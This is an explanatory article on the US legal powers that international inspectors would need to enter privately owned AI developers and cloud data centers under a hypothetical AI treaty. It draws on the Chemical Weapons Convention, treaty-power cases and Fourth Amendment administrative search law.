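# Legal authority to inspect privately owned AI developers and cloud providers

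## Why a treaty inspection of AI would have to enter private companies

Arms control treaties often allow officials of another state, or staff of an international body such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, to enter a country and check that its government is complying. Researchers have proposed similar treaties for artificial intelligence, for instance to limit how much computation anyone may use to train a new model, but none exists as of December 2026. Such a treaty would raise a legal problem that treaties on missiles and warheads raise far less often. It would bind states, but the computers that train AI models, the models themselves and the records of their training belong mostly to private companies. A government that accepted inspections would be promising access to buildings and records it does not own, and it could keep that promise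 only if its own law gave it authority over the owners.

Inspectors would have to enter AI companies' facilities because little of what they need to check is visible from outside. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, notes that satellite images reveal the rough scale of a data center. Other sources may reveal roughly what hardware it contains. But the same chips can train a new model, run an old one or do something unrelated. Every nuclear arms agreement before the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 relied on what each side could find out for itself. That worked for missile silos, which are visible from orbit, but it would not work for the calculations inside a data center.

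### Who owns the machines and who holds the records

Two kinds of company matter most. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most capable general-purpose models. Cloud providers, such as Microsoft and Amazon, own data centers and rent out computing power to developers and other customers. The research organization Epoch AI, which estimates who owns and who uses the world's AI chips, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and instead rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. By its median estimates, at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing power in late 2025, up from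 63% in early 2024.

Inspectors may need internal company records even when a developer's parent company owns the chips, as with Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's computing capacity at about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide chiefly because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other AI work, which only Google's internal records would show. SpaceX develops its own models and also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, so an inspector in a SpaceX building might be looking at a competitor's work.

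The developer holds the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model. The developer also holds the training code, the training data and, in most cases, the inference logs, which record what users sent to a model and what it answered. The cloud provider holds the building, the chips and the usage records that show which customer used which machines and when. But the provider's machines also hold the weights while a model trains or runs. Cloud companies also run developers' models for their own customers, and according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the developer may then lack operational control over the computing.

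Inspections would also affect third parties. Epoch AI finds that organizations other than the top labs account for much of the world's AI computing, so a bank's or hospital's work may be running a few racks away from the model under inspection. The logs also contain messages from users who have never heard of the treaty.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes what inspectors would ask for: visits to count chips and install cameras, checks on a registry of how the chips have been used, repeat runs of some of the declared work, tests on models, and interviews. The table matches such requests to the companies that would have to meet them.

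| What inspectors might ask for | Who usually holds it | Legal power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to a data hall and a count of its chips | Cloud provider, or the developer's parent company | Entering premises |
| Purchase records and serial numbers of chips | Cloud provider, chip seller | Demanding documents |
| Usage records for the machines | Cloud provider | Demanding documents |
| Training code, training data, records of past runs | Developer | Demanding documents |
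| Inference logs | Developer, sometimes the cloud provider | Demanding documents |
| Tests on a model | Developer, which controls the weights | Testing a model |
| Interviews | Present and former staff of both | Taking testimony |

### Four powers

A government that has one of the powers in the table does not thereby have the others.

Inspectors who enter a site can compare chips' serial numbers with a register, trace the cables that join chips into a cluster, and fit cameras and seals. They cannot see what the chips were computing the week before, which is a serious gap for large clusters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a ceiling of 10^24 arithmetic operations for a single training run and estimates how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach it. At half their peak rate,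 sixteen H100 chips would take about two years. A cluster of 100,000 would take just under three hours, so an inspector who arrived the next day would find it running something else.

Inspectors can investigate past computing work by demanding documents. The provider's usage records could show that one customer occupied 100,000 chips for an afternoon, and the developer's code and logs could show what the chips were used for. Inspectors don't need to visit the site, and can send the demand to a head office far from the chips. However, the company under inspection keeps the records, and false records can look much like true ones. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest that inspectors re-run part of the declared work on computers both sides trust and check whether the results match.

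A warrant to search a building or an order to hand over files does not obviously oblige anyone to provide what inspectors need to test a model. To set the model tasks and measure its performance, inspectors need either a connection to the developer's systems or a copy of the weights and enough computing power to run the model. They also need some assurance that the model they are testing is the one the company actually trained or released.

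Taking testimory can settle what the files leave open, for example whether a hundred small jobs were really pieces of one large training run.

Witnesses interviewed in an inspection have their own rights and have often signed confidentiality agreements. Harack and colleagues doubt that inspectors can rely heavily on interviews when the stakes are high, because a state that intends to cheat could keep away witnesses who might expose it or staff the project with loyalists.

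### From the treaty to the door

Inspectors can enter a private company's site only after three legal steps. First, a treaty creates a duty for the state. A national law, known as implementing legislation, then creates corresponding duties for people and companies. Finally, an order, a warrant or the occupier's consent applies that law to a particular site.

Without a treaty, a government can inspect its own companies under domestic law, as it inspects slaughterhouses. Other governments would have no right to send inspectors and little reason to trust the findings it reported.

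Unless the treaty itself has the force of law in a country, the government needs a national law requiring companies to admit inspectors. Without one, it cannot guarantee the access it promised. If a security guard turned the inspectors away, the state would be in breach of the treaty, but neither the guard nor the company would have broken the law.

A law that allows inspections in general may still require a specific decision for each site and date. If officials skip that step, the company can go to court, and a treaty deadline may pass before the court rules. Consent is quicker, but a company can consent only to what it has the right to allow. A cloud provider can let inspectors into its data hall, but it is much less clear whether it can let them examine a tenant's model weights or the conversations of that tenant's users.

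Inspectors can also enter a data center and learn very little. They need someone to unlock the cages, log in and explain which racks belong to whom, and a law that only requires the company not to obstruct them will not secure that help.

### What two proposals ask of states

Published proposals treat the first link of this chain in detail and the others hardly at all. The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction, carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The draft would set up an international agency with a 15-member Executive Council, and its demands draw on all four powers:

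- Any cluster of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must stand in a declared facility, open to continuous on-site verification. States have 120 days to register these clusters by location, type, quantity and, where available, serial number.
- Before any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the state must hand over all the training code and give agency staff supervised access to the data. On request it must also supply saved copies of the model, including the finished one. Larger runs are forbidden.
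- The agency may test models, interview researchers and place auditors inside high-risk organizations.

Each of these obligations falls on a "Party", meaning a state, which is responsible for "any entity within its jurisdiction". The 16-chip threshold would cover OpenAI, whose fleet is about 100,000 times larger, as well as many firms and universities that are not considered frontier developers.

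The draft's Article X covers challenge inspections, which one state demands because it suspects another of a violation. A majority of the Executive Council must approve each inspection, and no state has to accept more than 20 a year unless the council changes the limit. The inspected state and the requesting state both approve the team. Once the agency calls for an inspection, the country where the site is located has 24 hours to admit the team. The article does not mention the site's owner or specify what that country should do if the owner refuses entry and a court cannot hear the case in time. In the meantime, officials of the agency or of other member states may inspect people and vehicles leaving the site. At a commercial data center, that would mean foreign officials searching a company's employees, which needs its own legal basis.

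The draft would require states to pass any laws they need to punish forbidden research, and it would bar the use of confidentiality agreements to silence whistleblowers. It would not require states to pass laws allowing inspectors to enter private companies. The draft is presented as an illustration, written by people who say they are not policymakers and not well versed in international law.

The fuller version by Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replaces the 15-member council with one initially made up of the United States and China, which decides by consensus. Either country could therefore block a challenge inspection on its own soil. The commentary covers companies in somewhat more detail. Large data centers could remain in private hands under monitoring, and a 1998 US statute on chemical weapons is cited as the precedent for binding industry. Scher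 and colleagues expect the legal powers to come from "a combination of existing and new authorities" and domestic officials to find the smaller data centers "using various powers", but they do not specify which powers.

The Oxford Martin report covers technique far more thoroughly, but its actors are also states. Harack and colleagues define the Prover, the party that must demonstrate compliance, as a state. They also ask who should deal with the companies. Under direct verification, another state or an international body examines the activity itself. Under indirect verification, a domestic regulator examines it and the outsiders assess the regulator. They expect the inspecting side to prefer direct verification because the information is more reliable, and the inspected side to prefer indirect verification because that lets it shield its secrets. They then set the question aside and assume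 direct verification throughout.

Whether the inspector is a national regulator or a foreign official matters a great deal to a company. Courts already know how to review a national regulator's powers, whereas a foreign inspector needs a statute that authorizes entry. Scher and Thiergart avoid the problem in another way, by imagining that major AI projects will involve the state in the future, in which case governments could grant access to many sites themselves. The ownership figures for 2025 do not show that kind of state involvement.

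### Who sends the inspectors under existing treaties

Past treaties give some guidance on whether inspectors would be foreign officials or international staff. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, June 2026) examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Institutions supplied the inspectors in 47.4% of cases under treaties among many states, but in 4.9% under treaties between two states, where the parties otherwise inspected each other. The paper's explanation is that two governments can manage mutual visits, but hundreds of such pairings are hard to coordinate, and a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

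Inspectors from international institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, has cameras and seals at declared nuclear sites. By contrast, all ten clauses that protect a state's own satellites and sensors from interference, and all seven bans on concealment, come from two-party treaties.

These percentages come from a two-day research sprint and cover what states wrote into treaties, not how well the inspections worked. They also classify inspectors by who sends them, not sites by who owns them, so they don't show how the treaties treat private owners. Andersson Sundén and colleagues see limits to the comparison. The same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, whereas chemical inspectors can often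 check whether a substance is present. AI capabilities also change every 6 to 24 months, while the chemical weapons protocols of 1997 largely still hold. Pay is another obstacle, since international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior engineers at frontier developers earn perhaps $500,000 to $3 million. The people best able to read a training log may therefore be former employees of the inspected company or hope to work there next, which would give its competitors reason to worry.

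The proposal would create a new organization with three layers of inspection. The first is continuous monitoring of power-grid data, chip exports, cloud usage patterns, and measurements that companies volunteer. The second is on-site visits, which would be routine at the largest facilities and would take place elsewhere after an anomaly or a state's request. Utilities, chip sellers and cloud providers hold much of the data for the first layer, so the organization would depend on powers to demand documents, or on the companies' goodwill, well before it asked to enter a building.

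The third layer is a right of challenge that unusual computing activity would trigger automatically. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want the trigger to be automatic because states tend not to call for a formal challenge inspection when the suspect has a powerful patron. An automatic trigger might also help in court, since a judge may find it easier to approve a search based on a published threshold than one based on a rival government's suspicion.

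## How a treaty comes to bind an American company

The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, but no American company had a legal duty to admit the treaty's inspectors until late 1998. The Convention bans chemical weapons and sends OPCW staff into privately owned chemical plants, so it is the closest existing model for an AI treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014) traces its path through Washington:

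- Signature, January 13, 1993. The United States signed in Paris. A signature alone did not commit it to carry out the treaty.
- Senate consent, April 1997. The Constitution requires the votes of two thirds of the senators present. A Senate committee had held hearings in two earlier Congresses, but supporters apparently lacked the votes. The Senate finally agreed under pressure from the treaty's own deadlines, and attached pages of conditions. The treaty then bound the United States, but it still did not bind companies.
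- Legislation, 1998. Congress put the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act near the end of a spending bill of more than 900 pages. This Act created duties for companies.

For more than a year, the United States had promised inspectors access but had no statute that allowed it to enforce that access. The Senate passed its version of the Act only after compromises to protect businesses during inspections. AI companies would have the same chance to bargain after an AI treaty took effect.

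### Why ratification is not enough

US courts can apply a self-executing treaty as law as soon as it takes effect. A non-self-executing treaty binds the United States toward other countries, but courts cannot enforce it against anyone at home until Congress passes a statute. Extradition treaties are usually self-executing. *Bond v. United States* (Kloster 2013), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, explains that the chemical weapons treaty is not self-executing because it requires the United States to adopt "the necessary measures" without specifying them.

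The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellin v. Texas* (2008). Texas had convicted José Medellín, a Mexican national, of murder, and nobody had told him about his treaty right to contact the Mexican consulate. The International Court of Justice ruled that he and 50 other Mexicans were entitled to have their cases reviewed, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. The Texas courts refused, and the Supreme Court upheld their decision. Under the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's rulings. Chief Justice John Roberts read that phrase as a promise of future action by Congress and the President, which judges could not enforce in the meantime.

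The Court also held that only Congress, not the President acting alone, can turn a non-self-executing treaty into domestic law. A president who had ratified a non-self-executing AI treaty could not rely on it to order Microsoft to open a data center to inspectors, but could still use any powers that existing statutes grant.

Some lawyers reject the distinction between treaties that take effect as domestic law on their own and treaties that need legislation first, because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes "all Treaties" the law of the land. One of them argued this in *Medellin v. Texas*, a Federalist Society online debate about the Supreme Court case of the same name. Ted Cruz, who represented Texas in the case and later became a senator, replied that the distinction goes back at least 200 years. Courts follow the distinction, so the drafters of an AI treaty would have to plan for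 it.

In principle, the treaty itself could order companies to admit inspectors, if the text were precise enough for a court to apply directly. But the President and two thirds of the senators present would then have to agree on every detail, and changing a chip threshold later could require the consent of every other party. US lawyers also generally accept that only a statute can create a federal crime, and a duty to admit inspectors is weak if companies face no penalty for refusing.

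The statute also has to settle details such as which agency escorts the inspectors, how much notice the company gets and when a judge must approve the visit. John Yoo's *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution* (1998) quotes a draft of the chemical weapons Act that made it illegal "for any person to fail or refuse to permit entry or inspection".

### The clause that obliges states to legislate

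Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each state to adopt the measures needed to carry out the treaty, "in accordance with its constitutional processes". In particular, the state must prohibit "natural and legal persons" (people and companies) on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids the state to do, and must back that prohibition with criminal law.

*Bond v. United States* (Sloss 2015), a law review essay, explains why the negotiators wanted to cover private owners. David Sloss had worked on arms control verification for the US government. If companies could lawfully stockpile toxic chemicals, inspectors would struggle to show that a stockpile belonged to a company and not to the government. In many countries, the government could also seize the stockpile whenever it decided to break the treaty. Both concerns apply to AI chips. A government could take over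 a private cluster and use it the same day.

Article VII covers forbidden conduct, while the inspectors' right to enter comes from other parts of the Convention. The US Act had to cover both. An AI treaty would do well to require explicitly that each government punish forbidden training runs and make companies admit and help inspectors.

### Can a treaty give Congress new powers?

Congress can legislate only under powers the Constitution grants it, and the states keep the rest. Lawyers have argued for over a century about whether a treaty gives Congress additional power.

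Lower federal courts had struck down an act of Congress regulating the hunting of migratory birds, which they saw as a matter for the states. The United States then made a treaty with Britain to protect birds that flew between the United States and Canada, and Congress passed a new statute to carry it out. Missouri sued, and in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. wrote that if the treaty was valid, "there can be no dispute about the validity of the statute". On that reading, a treaty lets Congress pass laws it could not otherwise pass.

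Lawfare's *Bond v. United States and the Treaty Power Debate* notes that Holmes stressed a narrower point in the opinion, that the birds crossed borders and so no country could protect them alone. Supporters of an AI treaty could make a similar argument, because a model trained in one country can be copied to another within hours.

The question came up again in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bond v. United States* (2014), a prosecution under the chemical weapons Act. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband was the father of her closest friend's unborn child. She stole an arsenic compound from her employer and bought another toxic chemical on Amazon. She went to the friend's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend's only injury was a minor thumb burn, which she rinsed with water. Federal prosecutors charged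 Bond with mail theft and with possessing and using a chemical weapon, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

All nine justices agreed to reverse the decision against her, but six, led by Roberts, avoided the constitutional question. They reasoned that the states normally punish local assaults, and that courts should not assume Congress meant to change this unless it clearly said so. The Act's definition covered almost any harmful chemical used for a non-peaceful purpose. Roberts wrote that a literal reading would make a parent who poisoned the family goldfish with vinegar a federal criminal. The majority found no clear sign that Congress had intended the Act to reach that far.

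Sloss thinks the majority misunderstood the treaty. The negotiators deliberately made the definition broad and allowed no exception for small amounts, because a total ban is much easier to verify than a limit on quantity. A limit would require detailed inventories and more intrusive inspections to check them. The drafters of an AI treaty might choose a low threshold for similar reasons. After *Bond*, a court might hesitate to apply vague wording to the university laboratories that a threshold of 16 chips would cover. Congress could reduce that risk by putting the threshold in the statute and listing the kinds of owner it applies to.

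In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bond v. United States*, Justices Antonin Scalia, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito each wrote a concurring opinion and would have decided the constitutional question. All three thought that the Act plainly covered Bond's conduct but that the Constitution did not allow it to.

Scalia, joined by Thomas, rejected *Holland*. The Constitution lets Congress pass laws to carry out the power "to make Treaties". In his view, this allows Congress to hire negotiators, or even spies to watch the other side, but Congress needs some other power to enforce the treaty once it exists. Otherwise, he wrote, Congress could use a treaty with Latvia to ban guns near schools, although the Court had held in 1995 that Congress had no power to impose such a ban.

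Thomas argued that treaties themselves may regulate dealings with other nations but not purely domestic affairs. Alito agreed that a treaty must address a matter of legitimate international concern. He accepted that controlling real chemical weapons was such a matter but did not think Bond's assault was.

The Constitutional Accountability Center's *Trick or Treaty Power* argues against Scalia that a power to make treaties is worth little without a power to enforce them, because other countries would stop signing. Dodge (2014) notes in *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties* that only two justices adopted Scalia's view. The Court has become more conservative since then, so the 2014 count is a weak guide to how it would rule today.

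### Why the dispute probably matters little for AI

Even under Scalia's view, Congress could probably require frontier developers and cloud providers to admit inspectors. Scalia called Congress's other powers "quite robust", and they include the Commerce Clause power over trade among the states and with foreign countries. Frontier developers rent computing power from other companies and sell their services nationwide and abroad, and most of their chips are imported.

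Dodge adds that Congress may also punish offenses against international law under the Define and Punish Clause. The justices in *Bond* considered only the treaty power because the government had given up its Commerce Clause argument in the trial court.

The commerce power extends to small owners too. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court let Congress ban marijuana that people grew at home for their own use, because all such growing taken together affects the national market. A university cluster of 20 chips would be easier to connect to commerce than homegrown marijuana. The hardest case might be a ban on AI research by someone who sells nothing and publishes the results for free, though data center inspections do not depend on such a ban. The ban would look more like the law on guns near schools, which the Court found to be outside the commerce power, and it would also raise free speech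 objections.

*Bond* may still affect how courts read such a law. Verdict's *The Supreme Court Ducks a Treaty Power Question but Raises Broader Questions* (2014) warns that judges could use the majority's demand for clear wording to narrow statutes based on the commerce power as well. An AI inspection Act would be safer if Congress stated in the text that it rests on both the commerce power and the treaty.

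### Constitutional limits that a treaty cannot remove

Individual rights still apply when the government acts under an international agreement. *Reid v. Covert* (1957) involved two American civilians who had killed their husbands, one on an air base in Britain and the other on an army base in Japan. The government claimed that agreements with those countries allowed it to try the women in military courts. The Supreme Court disagreed, and the main opinion stated that no agreement with a foreign nation can free the government "from the restraints of the Constitution".

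An AI company could therefore invoke the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, against a treaty inspection just as it could against a domestic one. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state take account of its constitutional duties on property rights and searches when it grants access for a challenge inspection, but the state may not use those duties to hide a violation. Yoo thought it unclear how this would work in practice. Without a similar clause, an AI treaty could force the United States to choose between violating the treaty and violating its Constitution.

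The Constitution also limits who can carry out the inspections. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required state officials to run federal background checks on handgun buyers, because Congress can't order states to enforce a federal program. State utility regulators may know how much electricity a data center uses, and local building officials may have its plans, but Congress could not order either group to inspect it. They could volunteer, perhaps in return for federal money. Otherwise a federal agency would need its own staff, which would be a modest burden if inspections concentrated on the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power, but a heavy one if they extended to every cluster of 16 chips.

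### The objection to foreign inspectors

Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the President nominates "Officers of the United States" and the Senate confirms them. Congress may let the President alone, the courts or heads of departments appoint lower-ranking officers. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that anyone "exercising significant authority pursuant to the laws of the United States" is an officer.

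Yoo, then a law professor at Berkeley, argued that OPCW inspectors fit this description. They would choose sites, decide what to examine and question employees, and US law would punish anyone who obstructed them. But no American official appoints or can dismiss them. If they abused their power, voters could not hold anyone responsible. The treaty also gives them immunity, so a company could not sue them for stealing its secrets.

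The Justice Department replied that the clause applies only to people who already work for the federal government. Yoo answered that Congress could then evade the clause by giving the Federal Election Commission's powers to a private campaign group. A second reply is that state officials without federal appointments have enforced federal laws since the early years of the republic. Yoo responded that these officials answer to their own voters and use powers that their states gave them.

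Practice since then favors the Justice Department. OPCW teams have inspected American chemical plants for more than two decades, and no court appears to have stopped them on this ground. That is some evidence that the objection is weak, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on it.

Yoo also proposed remedies. Inspectors could get their authority from the owner's consent, through a contract, but this would fail in a challenge inspection of an unwilling company. Alternatively, Congress could bar prosecutors from using what the inspectors found. Yoo also proposed requiring a warrant from a federal judge before each inspection. Roger Pilon of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, told senators that he shared Yoo's objection, but he feared that if Americans gained the protection of a warrant, other countries would claim it too, and the inspections would lose their value. His fear is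 more convincing if the judge can refuse a warrant for any reason than if the judge only checks that the treaty covers the site and the team has followed the rules.

A treaty between the United States and China would make the objection more serious, since the inspectors might be employees of a rival government. Congress could avoid most of the problem by giving the power of entry to officers of a US agency and letting foreign inspectors accompany them. The foreign inspectors would then have no legal power over the company. But they would depend on American officers to get them into the places they need to inspect, and China would probably ask for the same arrangement on its own territory.

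The statute would still need to address how sites are chosen. Yoo objected that the OPCW could pick American sites without following any standard a US court could enforce. Congress could meet that objection by writing into the statute an automatic trigger like the one Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose.

### Treaty, congressional-executive agreement or political accord

An international commitment on AI can take forms other than a Senate treaty. One is a congressional-executive agreement, which both houses approve by simple majority, as they did with the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). Another is a political accord, a statement of intent that does not bind even the governments that make it.

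| Form | Approval in the United States | Effect on a company by itself | What compulsory inspection would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate treaty | Two thirds of the senators present | Usually none | A separate Act of Congress |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Majorities in both houses | Whatever duties the approving Act contains | Nothing more, if that Act includes inspection powers |
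| Political accord | None; the President can make it alone | None | An existing statute or a new one |

Congress can approve a congressional-executive agreement and impose duties on companies in a single Act. That would avoid the gap between ratification and legislation that delayed chemical inspections. The agreement also needs fewer Senate votes than a treaty, although a minority can usually still block the bill by filibuster.

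Lawyers disagree about when the Constitution allows this shortcut. Dorf on Law's *Uh oh, I appear to agree with John Bolton and John Yoo* (2009) recalls that in the 1990s Laurence Tribe argued that NAFTA was invalid because it was not a treaty, while Bruce Ackerman and David Golove defended it. In 2009, John Bolton and John Yoo, both former Bush administration officials, accepted such agreements for NAFTA and earlier economic deals but not for climate change or the International Criminal Court, as Reason's *John Yoo Worries About Presidential Presumption* reports. Opinio Juris' *Yoo and Bolton Against Congressional-Executive Agreements (But See Yoo)* (2009) replies that past practice is the better guide, and that this practice can change.

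Past practice does not settle how an AI agreement would be approved. Rules on the sale of chips and cloud services would resemble a trade deal, but inspections and limits on training would resemble arms control, and presidents have usually submitted arms control agreements to the Senate as treaties. One exception is the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on nuclear missiles, which both houses of Congress approved.

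The dispute may matter less to a company than to the Senate. If Congress has required inspections under its commerce power, the company probably has to admit the inspectors even if a court later finds that the international agreement took the wrong form.

A political accord is the quickest kind of agreement to make, and a president can abandon it just as quickly. Companies could cooperate voluntarily, but to compel them, the government would have to rely on powers Congress had already granted for other purposes.

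## The Fourth Amendment and inspections of business premises

An Act of Congress that required AI companies to admit inspectors would still have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which lets judges issue warrants only on "probable cause". In a criminal case, that means good reason to believe that a search will find evidence of a crime. Treaty inspectors have no such reason for a routine visit, which follows a regular schedule or selection rule and is meant to confirm that nothing is wrong.

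US courts treat an inspection of business premises as an administrative search if its purpose is to check compliance with regulations rather than to gather evidence of a crime. The rules for these searches come from cases about apartments, mines, junkyards and hotels. No court appears to have applied them to an AI data center, so lawyers have to reason by analogy from those cases.

### How the warrant rules developed

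In 1959 the Supreme Court let a Baltimore health official inspect a house for rats without a warrant. It changed course eight years later in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (Hans, 2018, *Curing Administrative Search Decay*). Camara had repeatedly refused to let San Francisco housing inspectors into his apartment without a warrant. The Court ruled that inspectors need a warrant if the occupant objects.

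It also made that warrant, known as an administrative warrant, easy to get. A judge can grant it without evidence about the particular building if the building meets reasonable standards that the legislature or agency has set for choosing sites. Those standards may be based on the time since the last inspection, the type of building or the condition of the area. In *See v. City of Seattle*, decided the same day, the Court applied the warrant requirement to fire inspections of a commercial warehouse.

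Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases* traces the exceptions that soon followed. In *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), the Court accepted that Congress could authorize warrantless inspections of liquor sellers, because governments had long supervised the trade closely. In *United States v. Biswell* (1972), it extended the exception to gun dealers, although the federal statute was recent. It reasoned that dealers knew the law provided for regular inspections, and that inspectors could not enforce it effectively if they needed warrants. Courts call such trades closely regulated industries.

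In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court struck down federal safety inspectors' power to enter workplaces without a warrant. The law that granted this power covered practically every business in interstate commerce and let inspectors choose whom to visit and when. The Court expected most businesses to consent to inspections. For the others, the government could get an administrative warrant by showing that it had picked the site under a general plan. Three dissenting justices objected that a warrant this easy to get diluted the constitutional requirement.

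In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a federal system of warrantless mine inspections. The law required inspectors to visit underground mines at least four times a year and surface mines at least twice, without notice, and to apply detailed safety standards. If a mine operator refused entry, the government had to go to court, where the operator could contest the search. The Court also stopped requiring that an industry have a long history of government regulation, because that requirement would have exempted new industries with grave hazards, such as nuclear power, from such inspections.

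### The *Burger* test and the *Patel* decision

In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Court upheld inspections of junkyards that dismantled cars, and settled on three conditions for searching a closely regulated business without a warrant:

1. A substantial government interest lies behind the regulation.
2. The regulation would not work if inspectors had to get warrants.
3. The inspection program is certain and regular enough to replace a warrant. It must tell owners what to expect and limit the inspectors' choice of time, place and scope.

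The Supreme Court allowed junkyard inspections even though many were likely to uncover stolen cars, because a state may address the same problem through both regulation and criminal law.

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) made the exception harder to use. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand, and an operator who refused risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court struck down the ordinance. It held that a business subject to an ordinary administrative search must have an opportunity for precompliance review, in which a neutral decision maker reviews the demand before the business faces a penalty.

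The city replied that hotels were closely regulated. The Court said that in 45 years it had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It reasoned that running a hotel poses no comparable inherent danger and that most rules for hotels resemble those for other businesses. The majority added that the ordinance would have failed the *Burger* test even if hotels were closely regulated.

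### Applying the test to a data center

If Congress ordered AI inspections without warrants, the first condition should be easy to meet, since a government that has signed an arms control treaty has an obvious interest in showing that it complies. Whether the inspections met the other two conditions would depend on what the inspectors wanted to do.

| Inspection step | Could the company defeat it while a judge considered a warrant? | Could a statute set its limits in advance? |
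|---|---|---|
| Counting chips in a large hall | Probably not, because moving them takes too long | Yes, by site, type of chip and number of visits |
| Seeing what the chips are computing | Yes, by stopping or switching the job | Yes, by listing the permitted readings |
| Reading past usage records | Possibly, by altering them | Yes, by customer, date and type of record |
| Metering power or network traffic continuously | The question hardly applies, since no judge could rule on every reading | Yes, if every meter collects the same data |
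| Entering a site because another country suspects it | It depends on what inspectors are looking for | Only with difficulty |

Some inspections must come as a surprise because a company can switch computing jobs quickly, but the government can still get a warrant first. A judge can issue one after hearing only from the government, so that the company learns of it when the inspectors arrive. In *Patel*, Los Angeles argued that hotels would falsify their registers if they had time to object, and the Court pointed to this kind of warrant as one solution. Courts would probably give the same answer to a regulator worried about falsified usage records.

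The government could argue that a training run might reach a legal limit before officials could get a warrant. At the rate Scher and colleagues estimate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would reach their proposed limit for a training run in under three hours. But a judge on call could rule on a short application in less time, and officials who learned of a forbidden run in progress might not need a warrant under the separate exception for emergencies. In *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), the Court let firefighters enter a burning building without a warrant, but generally required warrants for later visits to investigate the cause.

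Continuous monitoring fits the second condition better, and a case about lobster boats supports this. Maine requires boats with federal lobster permits to carry a GPS tracker that records their position once a minute whenever they are in the water, even at the dock or on a private trip. Frank Thompson, a lobsterman, argued that the state could meet its goals with less tracking. In *Thompson v. Wilson* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit rejected his claim. It held that the state must show a need to search without a warrant, but does not have to use the least intrusive method. If crews reported their own positions or switched the trackers on and off, the data could be skewed. A court could likewise find that a cloud provider's reports of its own power use could be skewed.

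The tracking rule also left officials little discretion. *Court sides with government regulators over tracking commercial lobster boats* (Noyes, 2025) reports that the court called the searches "minimally intrusive" and clear in timing and scope. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thompson's appeal on October 5, 2026 (ABC News, *Supreme Court declines to hear case of a lobster fisherman*, 2026), so the decision stands, though a refusal to hear a case does not endorse the ruling below. The decision has limited value for AI because the lobstermen had conceded in the trial court that their industry was closely regulated, which an AI company would not do. The appeals court would not let Thompson withdraw the concession.

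Congress could meet the third condition by copying the mining law. It could require a fixed number of visits a year to every cluster above a certain size, and list what inspectors may examine, such as serial numbers, cables and meters. Challenge inspections fit this condition badly because the choice of site would rest on a foreign government's suspicion, which gives the company even less protection than the inspectors' free choice in *Barlow's*. The automatic trigger that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose would also help with this problem.

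### Is frontier AI a closely regulated industry?

The *Burger* test helps the government only if frontier AI is a closely regulated industry. As of December 2026, it almost certainly is not. Data centers need permits and pay taxes, but so do most businesses. An idle data center is no more dangerous than a warehouse, since the harm depends on what someone computes there. The *Patel* majority noted that people can misuse practically any commercial premises, and did not accept this as a reason to treat hotels like gun shops.

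Since then, lower courts have mostly been cautious about applying the label. *Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellants* (Bershteyn, Drylewski and colleagues, 2026) lists federal appeals court decisions that refused it to doctors, animal kennels, pornography producers and charter fishing boats. The brief was written for a company that opposes the label, but it also acknowledges decisions that applied it. One concerned trucking, where Congress had collected evidence about exhausted drivers since 1935. Another concerned adult entertainment clubs, where the city had evidence of links to human trafficking.

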